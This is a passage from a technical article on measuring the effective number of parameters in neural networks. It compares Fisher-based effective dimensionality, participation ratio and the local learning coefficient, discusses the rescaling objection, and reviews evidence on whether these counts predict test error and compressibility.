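| Rank | How many independent output changes can small steps make? | 1,001 |
| Effective dimensionality, z = 0.01 | How much of the prior variance do the data remove, in units of whole directions? | 995 |
| Effective dimensionality, z = 1 | The same, with fewer data or a narrower prior | 635 |
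| Effective dimensionality, z = 100 | The same, with fewer still | 20 |
| Eigenvalues of at least 100 | How many directions pass a fixed threshold? | 1 |
| Participation ratio | How many equal eigenvalues would be as concentrated? | 283 |
| Trace over largest eigenvalue | How many copies of the top direction would give the total sensitivity? | 20 |
| Outliers | How many eigenvalues stand apart from the rest? | 1 |
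| df of a least-squares fit | How closely do the fitted values follow the noise? | 1,001 |
| LLC at a generic point | How fast does the volume of good parameters shrink? | 500.5 |

The outlier causes much of the difference between these counts. It accounts for only 5% of the sum of the eigenvalues but 68% of the sum of their squares, which makes the participation ratio much smaller than the rank. If the hidden biases were zero, the outlier would disappear, the participation ratio would rise from 283 to about 800, the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue would rise from 20 to about 400, and the rank would stay at 1,001.

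At z = 100, the effective dimensionality is 20 although only one eigenvalue exceeds the threshold. The top direction contributes about 0.5, and each of the other thousand contributes about 0.02. The total matches the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue because, when z equals λ_max, each term λ_i/(λ_i + z) is between half of λ_i/λ_max and all of it. Their sum, the effective dimensionality, is therefore between half of the trace divided by λ_max and all of it.

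The LLC is half the rank because each sensitive direction adds ½ to the exponent of the volume. The same factor of ½ appears in the average loss. If the posterior density along v_i is proportional to exp(−½Nλ_ix²), then x² averages 1/(Nλ_i), so the extra loss ½λ_ix² averages 1/(2N), whatever λ_i is. Chen and colleagues accordingly find that a quadratic loss of rank K has a capacity of K/2. Doubling the LLC makes it comparable to a number of parameters, and gives 1,001 here.

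The rank alone gives only an upper limit on the LLC, which is about 250,750 here by the bound proved in *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*. The exact value comes from the symmetries.

At special points, half the rank of F can be far below the LLC. Suppose the target is a constant and W, b and u are all zero. Only the output bias s then affects the output to first order, so F has rank 1. The loss near this point is the square of one coordinate plus |Wᵀu|², which is small if either the thousand entries of u or a thousand combinations of the entries of W are small. The volume of parameters with loss below ε shrinks as ε^500.5, up to a logarithmic factor. The LLC is therefore still 500.5, while half the rank is 0.5.

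### How sample size enters

The threshold z = 1/(Nτ²) falls as the number of observations N increases, so the effective dimensionality of a fixed matrix can only grow with more data. If the prior variance τ² for the linear network is 1/1,000, the variance of its random starting weights, the three values of z in the table correspond to 10, 1,000 and 100,000 observations.

The sample also affects F itself. Ten observations with one output cannot determine 20 directions, so the result for z = 100 is impossible for a real sample of ten. Using the F of the actual sample corrects this:

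| Observations | z | N_eff, F from unlimited inputs | N_eff, F from the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 635 | about 480 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 995 | 995 |

The linear network's smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 1, so its count of determined directions stops growing once z is well below 1. If a spectrum has no gap, the count doesn't level off in this way. In the language model of Meterez and colleagues, the i-th eigenvalue of F is roughly proportional to i^(−0.96) over the measured range. Within that range, the number of eigenvalues above z grows as N^1.04, so ten times as much data would determine about eleven times as many directions. An effective dimensionality for such a model is therefore hard to interpret without the values of N and τ² used to compute it.

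In classifiers, the softmax factor also complicates the count, because it shrinks F as predictions become confident. Vu fitted logistic regressions with 784 weights to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The trace of the estimated Fisher matrix was about 69 with the strongest penalty on the weights and 0.0008 with none. Since N_eff cannot exceed tr F/z, the model without a penalty has an effective dimensionality below 0.1 at z = 0.01, despite its 784 weights. The value is this low because the model's predictions are very confident.

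### The rescaling objection

The main objection to counting eigenvalues is that they can change while the function stays the same. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, built their argument on the rescaling of rectified linear units. A single unit with two positive weights is enough to show it:

f(x) = a · max(0, wx).

Scale the inputs so that x², counted as zero for negative x, averages one. As for f(x) = awx, the only non-zero eigenvalue of F is then a² + w², which changes when the weights are rescaled:

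| a | w | Largest eigenvalue | N_eff at z = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.99 |

By MacKay's count, the same function has almost no effective parameters in the first row and almost exactly one in the last.

For a network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second layer's by α turns the Hessian H into DHD, where D is diagonal with entries 1/α for the first layer and α for the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that at any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, a suitable choice of α can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, if the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, at least r − n eigenvalues can exceed any chosen value at once. With r = 30,000 and n = 1,280, that is at least 28,720 eigenvalues.

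Counts that depend only on the shape of the spectrum are not safe either. In the linear network, divide W and b by 10 and multiply u by 10:

| Count | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective dimensionality, z = 1 | 635 | 991 |
| Effective dimensionality, z = 100 | 20 | about 500 |
| Participation ratio | 283 | 1,001 |
| Trace over largest eigenvalue | 20 | about 980 |
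| Outliers | 1 | 0 |
| Rank | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| LLC | 500.5 | 500.5 |

After rescaling, the thousand slope directions all have eigenvalues close to 100, and the eigenvalue for the constant is 102. The rescaled network is equivalent to the original but has no outlier, so the outlier was a property of the weights.

Measuring volume instead of curvature does not solve the problem by itself. Dinh and colleagues show that for a network with one hidden layer, the connected region where the loss is within ε of a minimum has infinite volume, because it extends endlessly along the rescaling curve. The LLC avoids this by measuring how fast the volume of the low-loss region within a bounded neighbourhood shrinks as ε decreases.

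### Replies to the objection

Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare only models with the same parameterization. This rules out a change of coordinates, such as measuring weights in different units. But the rescaled linear network has the same parameterization as the original and differs only in its parameter values. Their restriction therefore solves the problem only if training also reaches comparable points in the networks being compared, which is more plausible when they share an initialization scheme and an optimizer.

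A penalty on squared weights can help because it is smaller for some equivalent settings than for others. For the two-weight unit, a² + w² and the largest eigenvalue are both smallest when a = w. For the linear network, the layer rescaling with the smallest sum of squared weights makes u about 5.8 times its original size, and the participation ratio there is almost 1,001.

One could also assign each function the lowest curvature among all the parameter settings that compute it. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) confirms that the largest eigenvalue can be arbitrarily high in such networks, but finds a lower limit that grows linearly with depth. For example, if a network multiplies L numbers that all equal one, the product's derivative with respect to each is one, so the only non-zero Fisher eigenvalue is L.

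*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) replies that a change of parameters must change the prior too. Measuring w in units ten times as large multiplies its diagonal entry in F by 100 and divides its prior variance by 100, so their product, which determines how much the data narrow the posterior, stays the same. In general, if the prior has covariance Σ, effective dimensionality depends only on the eigenvalues of ΣF. A linear change of coordinates θ = Gη turns ΣF into G⁻¹ΣFG, which has the same eigenvalues.

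This fully answers the objection about units, but not the one about equivalent points under a fixed prior. The prior does make some of those points much less plausible. With τ² = 1, the prior density at a = 10, w = 0.1 is about 2 × 10²¹ times lower than at a = w = 1. A Bayesian calculation that averages over the whole posterior accounts for this difference, but a count at one trained setting does not.

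The remaining reply is to use quantities that do not depend on the choice of coordinates. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates preserves the rank of F, because it turns F into GᵀFG with G invertible. It also preserves the LLC. The definition of degrees of freedom does not involve the parameters, but the number can change if training in the new coordinates produces a different fit.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses the Rényi entropy of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a family of measures that includes the logarithm of the participation ratio. It claims a narrower invariance, which covers rescaling of layers but not nonlinear changes of the parameters. The claim holds for the Hessian of a single layer, because rescaling the layer multiplies all of that Hessian's eigenvalues by the same factor, but it fails for the full Hessian, as the change from 283 to 1,001 shows.

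Vu proves that Fisher width is invariant if one transforms the set of parameter steps along with the coordinates. This transformation usually turns a ball into an ellipsoid. The effective Fisher dimension is always defined using a ball, so the invariance does not carry over to it.

The Fisher–Rao norm, which Vu credits to Liang and colleagues (2019), measures the length of the parameter vector itself with the Fisher matrix. Its square is θᵀFθ. For the two-weight unit, this is (2aw)², which depends only on the product aw. More generally, in a network of L layers with rectified linear units and no biases, multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. Differentiating at c = 1 gives Jθ = L·f, and for regression

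θᵀFθ = L² × (mean squared output).

The norm is therefore the same for every rescaling, but it is not a count of degrees of freedom, because doubling the outputs of such a network quadruples θᵀFθ without adding any.

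## Whether the counts predict test error

In linear regression with a correct prior, effective dimensionality gives the expected error on new data exactly. Maddox and colleagues adapt the formula from Dobriban and Wager (2018). With noise of variance one, the mean squared error on new observations at the same N inputs is

1 + N_eff/N.

The 1 is noise that no model can predict, and each direction that the data determine adds about 1/N. With 1,000 observations and an effective dimensionality of 100, the expected error is 1.1. The formula fails if the prior is wrong. For example, a prior that forces every coefficient close to zero makes N_eff small, but the predictions are poor if the true coefficients are large.

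The LLC has a similar role in singular learning theory. Chen and colleagues use results by Watanabe to show that, for large N, the test loss exceeds its limiting value by about LLC/N. This result applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, whereas most people use a single trained network. Upper bounds on test error apply more widely, but they don't show which of two networks within the bound has the lower error. Vu's conclusion that the Fisher spectrum governs generalization rests on such a bound. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the counts predict the performance of trained networks.

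### Double descent

Widening a network often lowers its test loss at first, then raises it around the width at which the network can just fit its training data, and then lowers it again. This pattern is called double descent. The number of parameters only increases with width, so it cannot track both the rise and the second fall.

In 2020, Maddox and colleagues tested whether effective dimensionality does better. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, at a range of widths on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. They computed N_eff from about 100 of the largest Hessian eigenvalues, using only the training data. Networks that could barely fit the training data had a high N_eff and a high test loss, and both fell as the networks became wider. The test loss showed double descent with the original labels, but the share of wrong predictions did so only when they corrupted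 20% of the labels.

They compared N_eff with several other measures. The strongest competitor was the logarithm of the path norm. To compute the path norm, one squares every weight, feeds an input of all ones through the network, adds up the outputs and takes the square root. The table gives the correlations with performance on new data, for networks with a training loss below 0.1:

| Networks compared | N_eff, test loss | N_eff, test error | Log path norm, test loss | Log path norm, test error |
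| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, varying width | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| The same, 20% wrong labels | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Convolutional networks, varying width and depth | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The log path norm does about as well as effective dimensionality, or better, although it isn't a count. Maddox and colleagues object that it is sensitive to details of the experiment and has no clear interpretation. When only the width varies, any quantity that falls steadily with width will correlate with a falling test loss. These correlations are therefore weak evidence for effective dimensionality specifically. A measure of flatness based on random steps in all directions even had a correlation of −0.84 with test loss, because it grew with network size.

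The cutoff on training loss matters because networks too small to fit the data can have a low N_eff and a high test loss. Including them would weaken or reverse the relationship.

Using only 100 eigenvalues also limits the ResNet18 result. An estimate from 100 positive eigenvalues cannot exceed 100, and a classifier with 100 classes has roughly that many outliers. The result therefore mostly measures how large the outliers are relative to z and gives little information about the flatter directions.

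Confidence could also explain part of the fall in N_eff. Wider networks may fit the training labels more confidently, which shrinks the softmax factor and with it the Hessian. The cutoff doesn't rule this out, because networks with training losses of 0.05 and 0.0005 both pass it. Maddox and colleagues mention that preliminary experiments with the tangent kernel, which has no softmax factor, gave similar results. That would count against this explanation, but they report no numbers.

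One experiment used networks small enough to compute every eigenvalue. The networks had layers of 20 units and were trained to separate two spirals, with 25 repetitions. As depth increased, test loss and N_eff both rose and then fell. When width varied instead, neither showed a second descent. The agreement between test loss and N_eff in small networks therefore does not depend on leaving out part of the spectrum.

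Their linear example is harder to explain. It has 200 observations, 20 features that contain the target plus noise, and a growing number of pure-noise features. They report that N_eff rises and falls with the test error. But in linear regression, F has the same non-zero eigenvalues as XXᵀ/N, where each column of X is a feature. Adding a feature x adds xxᵀ/N to this matrix, which cannot lower any eigenvalue, so N_eff cannot fall at a fixed z. The fall in their plot must come from a change in z, a change in the scale of the features, or the use of a different matrix. This argument does not apply to neural networks, where training can reach points with lower curvature as the network grows.

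### Width and depth together

Varying width and depth together is a better test, because networks with the same number of parameters can then have different shapes. Maddox and colleagues trained a grid of convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. Wide, shallow networks fitted the training data but had a higher test loss and a higher N_eff than deeper networks. Among networks with a low training loss, N_eff predicted test loss much better than the number of parameters did.

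The comparison breaks Maddox and colleagues' own rule of comparing only models with the same parameterization, because networks of different depths have different parameterizations. The correlation of 0.93 shows that N_eff was informative in this family of networks under one training procedure, but not that it would be informative for networks trained in different ways.

### Learning capacity

Chen and colleagues measure complexity by how quickly more data improve a model. Let U(N) be the average test loss after training on N examples. The learning capacity is

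C(N) = −N² dU/dN.

If the test loss follows U(N) = U_∞ + K/N, where U_∞ is its limit with unlimited data, then the capacity is K at every sample size. Suppose the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45 when N rises from 10,000 to 12,500. Then 1/N falls by 0.00002, so the capacity is about 0.05/0.00002 = 2,500. In theory, the capacity approaches the LLC as N grows.

The estimate needs no eigenvalues:

1. Choose about 15 sample sizes, from 200 to 50,000 for images, and draw four random datasets of each size.
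2. Divide each dataset into five parts. Train on four parts and test on the fifth, using each part as the test set once.
3. Repeat each training run from five random starts, for a total of 100 networks per sample size.
4. Fit a smooth curve to the average test losses and calculate C(N) from its slope. The fit assumes that C(N) follows an S-shaped curve in log N.

The method also works for models without weights to count, such as random forests. But it requires the test losses one would like to predict.

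These results use the largest sample sizes, 50,000 for images and 2 million for text. The image tasks are telling odd from even digits (MNIST) and recognizing ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). The text task is predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2). The last column is calculated from the others.

| Task | Model | Weights | Learning capacity | Test loss | C/N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
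| MNIST | Fully connected | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.09 | 0.012 |
| MNIST | LeNet, a small convolutional network | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | AllCNN, a convolutional network | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 0.53 | 0.091 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 0.43 | 0.116 |
| WikiText-2 | Recurrent network | 13.5 million | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 5.53 | 0.003 |
| WikiText-2 | LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory | 14.0 million | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 4.86 | 0.007 |

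Every capacity is less than 2% of the number of weights. On CIFAR-10 and WikiText-2, the model with the higher capacity has the lower test loss. The reverse is true on MNIST, where the uncertainties are almost as large as the estimates. WikiText-2 is the only task on which the two capacities differ by clearly more than their uncertainties.

Chen and colleagues use Kendall's τ to summarize the relationship between capacity and test loss. Among all pairs of models trained on the same number of examples, τ is the share in which the model with the higher capacity also has the higher test loss, minus the share in which it has the lower test loss. They average τ over sample sizes and report 0.40 for MNIST, 0.22 for CIFAR-10 and −0.03 for WikiText-2. Ignoring ties, ranking models by capacity therefore orders 70%, 61% and 48.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On four artificial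 datasets, τ was between 0.00 and 0.15.

The paper says that capacity "correlates well with the test loss" on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and acknowledges the poor result on WikiText-2. A rate of 61% is a weak basis for choosing between models. Averaging over sample sizes also hides that the order is wrong on CIFAR-10 at the full sample size.

The last column of the table suggests why the relationship is weak. If the capacity has levelled off, C/N is the amount by which unlimited data would still lower the test loss. For the LSTM, this is 0.007 out of 4.86. Its test loss is 0.67 lower than that of the other recurrent network, and almost all of that difference must lie in U_∞, the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Learning capacity does not measure U_∞. (The capacities of the LSTM and AllCNN were still rising, so C/N may understate what more data would do for them.)

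With little data, C/N is larger, so capacity should predict test loss better. In an experiment with fully connected networks of 10 to 100 hidden units on MNIST, test loss rose with capacity at every sample size from 200 to 10,000, but at 50,000 the slope was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues emphasize that test loss shows no double descent when plotted against capacity. They calculate capacity from how test loss changes with N, which makes this result less surprising.

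For a single architecture, τ was below −0.79, so higher capacity went with lower test loss. This is probably because the comparison includes different sample sizes, and more data both raises the capacity and lowers the loss. Any claim that low capacity goes with good performance should therefore be limited to comparisons at the same sample size.

Chen and colleagues also compared the capacity with the PAC-Bayes count of Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold. The two measures ranked the sample sizes almost identically for the fully connected network (τ = 0.99), but for LeNet τ was only 0.2 and not statistically significant. Estimating the capacity with a Langevin sampler instead of repeated training gave much larger values.

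### The LLC under different training settings

Lau and colleagues tested the LLC by changing how they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They varied one setting at a time:

- **Learning rate:** from 0.005 to 0.2, with batches of 512 images
- **Batch size:** from 16 to 1,024 images, with a learning rate of 0.01
- **Momentum:** from 0 to 0.9, with a learning rate of 0.05

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated LLC and raised the test accuracy. The LLC could distinguish networks that the training loss could not, because the loss reached zero in most runs. Each result is an average over five random starts. The learning-rate and batch-size results also held with a momentum of 0.9. A stronger penalty on squared weights lowered the LLC too.

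The direction of the effect is consistent, but a training setting can affect curvature and accuracy separately. For example, a high learning rate makes gradient descent unstable in sharp regions, so it pushes the network towards flatter ones whether or not flatness improves its predictions. A stricter test would keep the training settings fixed and check whether runs with lower LLCs have higher accuracy.

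It is also unclear how closely the estimates approximate the LLC, because the sampler fully explores only directions with eigenvalues well above log N/(NηT). This threshold is about 0.36 in the learning-rate experiment, which used N = 50,000 images, a sampler step size η of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and T = 3,000 steps. Directions with eigenvalues far below the threshold contribute to the estimate roughly in proportion to those eigenvalues, instead of one half each. Some of the reported fall in the LLC may therefore reflect a decrease in ordinary curvature.

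Lau and colleagues say they cannot calibrate the ResNet18 estimates because nobody knows the true values. They recommend comparing only models that share a context, and they used the same sampler settings throughout each experiment. They also removed failed runs by hand, including those with negative estimates, but report that these were too rare to change the curves.

Later work confirms that LLC estimates depend on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated the LLC of a single trained model with different values of γ, the strength of the pull towards the trained parameters. The estimate changed steadily with γ on a logarithmic scale, at several step sizes. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers also weight the loss by factors other than the 1/log N that the theory prescribes,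 because the sampler behaves better with them. LLCs from different papers are therefore comparable only if all these settings match.

Effective dimensionality has a similar problem, and using the same z for every network does not fully solve it. Suppose network A has 10 eigenvalues of 100, network B has 50 eigenvalues of 1, and all their other eigenvalues are zero:

| Threshold z | N_eff of A | N_eff of B |
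| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 10 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 |

A looks simpler at the lower threshold and B at the higher one. An experimenter who chooses z after seeing the test results could make either network look simpler by N_eff, so a fair test requires choosing z in advance.

### Low counts with poor predictions

A network can have a low count and still generalize badly. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) describes a regression on a sine-shaped function. A wide ReLU network memorized the training data, while a linear model with sine and cosine features learned the function. The ReLU network had the lower LLC. The paper mentions this only briefly and attributes it to the network's many redundancies.

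The result is consistent with the theory. The term LLC/N describes how far a model is from the best loss it could reach, but a network that has memorized its training data may be far from that best loss on new data. The result does rule out using the LLC alone to decide whether a network has memorized or generalized, at least when comparing different architectures.

The statistical degrees of freedom, df, give mixed evidence. Zhou and Landsittel's cross-validation estimate directly measures overfitting as the drop in log-likelihood from training data to held-out data. They trained a network with 101 parameters and continuous inputs on random labels. With the data and architecture fixed, making the weight penalty ten times stronger lowered df from 178 to 116 and the drop in log-likelihood from about 404 to 149, so a lower df went with less overfitting.

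The relationship reversed when they compared random labels with labels generated by a network of the same form as the one being trained. In the more flexible networks, df was usually higher with the generated labels, but the drop in log-likelihood was smaller. The network's predictions depended more on the training labels, and it also predicted new labels better, because the generated labels contained a pattern it could learn.

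The term "effective dimension" can be confusing because it is also used for the activations in a network's final layer, as well as for its weights. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses it for activations and reports that, after controlling for model size, networks with a higher effective dimension were more accurate. Maddox and colleagues found the opposite, but they used a different measure, and a network can represent its inputs along many directions while the data determine few combinations of its weights. The 2026 paper relates its measure to the trace of F divided by the largest eigenvalue, but only informally and under certain assumptions.

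### Removing directions from a trained network

Correlations between networks cannot show whether using fewer directions improves predictions. Bernstein and colleagues tested this more directly by deleting directions from trained networks.

One experiment used a small transformer that performs linear regression in context. Each input contains several pairs (x, y) with y = w·x, followed by a new x, and the model must infer w to predict the missing y. During training, the model saw only a limited set of vectors w. Its predictions for new vectors first improved, then got worse as it memorized the training set.

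Bernstein and colleagues then kept only the part of one feed-forward layer's weights that lay along its top Fisher eigenvectors. The model became better at new vectors and worse at those from training. The edit closed about half the gap to the best performance during training. The same edit to an attention layer made the model worse at both.

Their other experiments show that the effect depends on the layer. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. In the first layer, keeping about 45 eigenvectors left accuracy close to its maximum on real images but below 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, no number of eigenvectors separated the two accuracies.

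Deleting flatter directions can therefore improve predictions if those directions mainly store memorized examples or tasks, but it does harm if they store something useful. A network that uses fewer directions is not necessarily better. For example, Merullo and colleagues' similar edit to OLMo-2 also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Compression and low-dimensional fine-tuning

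For larger language models, much of the recent evidence concerns compression instead of test error. The minimum description length principle connects compression to counting parameters. Imagine sending someone a dataset by first describing a model and then describing the data with its help. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that if the model can represent the true distribution, there is a code whose extra length is

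LLC · log N − (m − 1) log log N,

up to a bounded term, where m is the multiplicity. The extra length is the cost of not knowing the true distribution in advance. If the LLC is 1,000, N is a million and m is 1, it is about 13,800 natural units, or 20,000 bits. Storing a million parameters at 16 bits each would take 16 million bits.

Urdshals and colleagues then compared the LLC with practical compression in the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compressed the models with several methods, including quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and factorization, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. For each training checkpoint, they measured how far they could compress the model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated LLCs were generally harder to compress. For quantization, the relationship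 was roughly linear over much of training.

This agreement supports LLC estimates at a scale where exact values are unknown. But the two measurements are similar by design. Both measure how much the loss rises when the weights are changed, by random noise in the sampler and by rounding errors in quantization. Their agreement shows that both detect how precisely the weights must be set, but not that a model with a lower LLC predicts new text better.

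*Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) reports a related result for individual layers of four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Layers with larger Hessian values were more sensitive to quantization and weight removal, as the quadratic approximation predicts. Such measurements help to decide which layers to compress, but they too don't show whether the counts predict test error.

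Low-dimensional fine-tuning measures a different quantity, the "intrinsic dimension" of a task. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of dimensions in which this training can still reach a chosen level of performance. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Aghajanyan and colleagues for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters. On one task, adjusting only 200 numbers gave 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

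In three dimensions, a random line usually misses another line but meets a plane. Similarly, a random 200-dimensional subspace of a P-dimensional space usually meets a flat set of good solutions only if that set has at least P − 200 dimensions. If the good solutions formed such a set, the task would constrain about 200 directions and leave the rest flat.

Those 200 directions belong to the fine-tuning task. They do not include the directions that RoBERTa's original training data determined, although the model relies on what it learned from those data to solve the new task. The number also depends on the performance target, since reaching 99% of full performance would take at least as many dimensions as reaching 90%. Urdshals and colleagues say it is unclear how this number relates to the effective dimension of the whole pretrained model.
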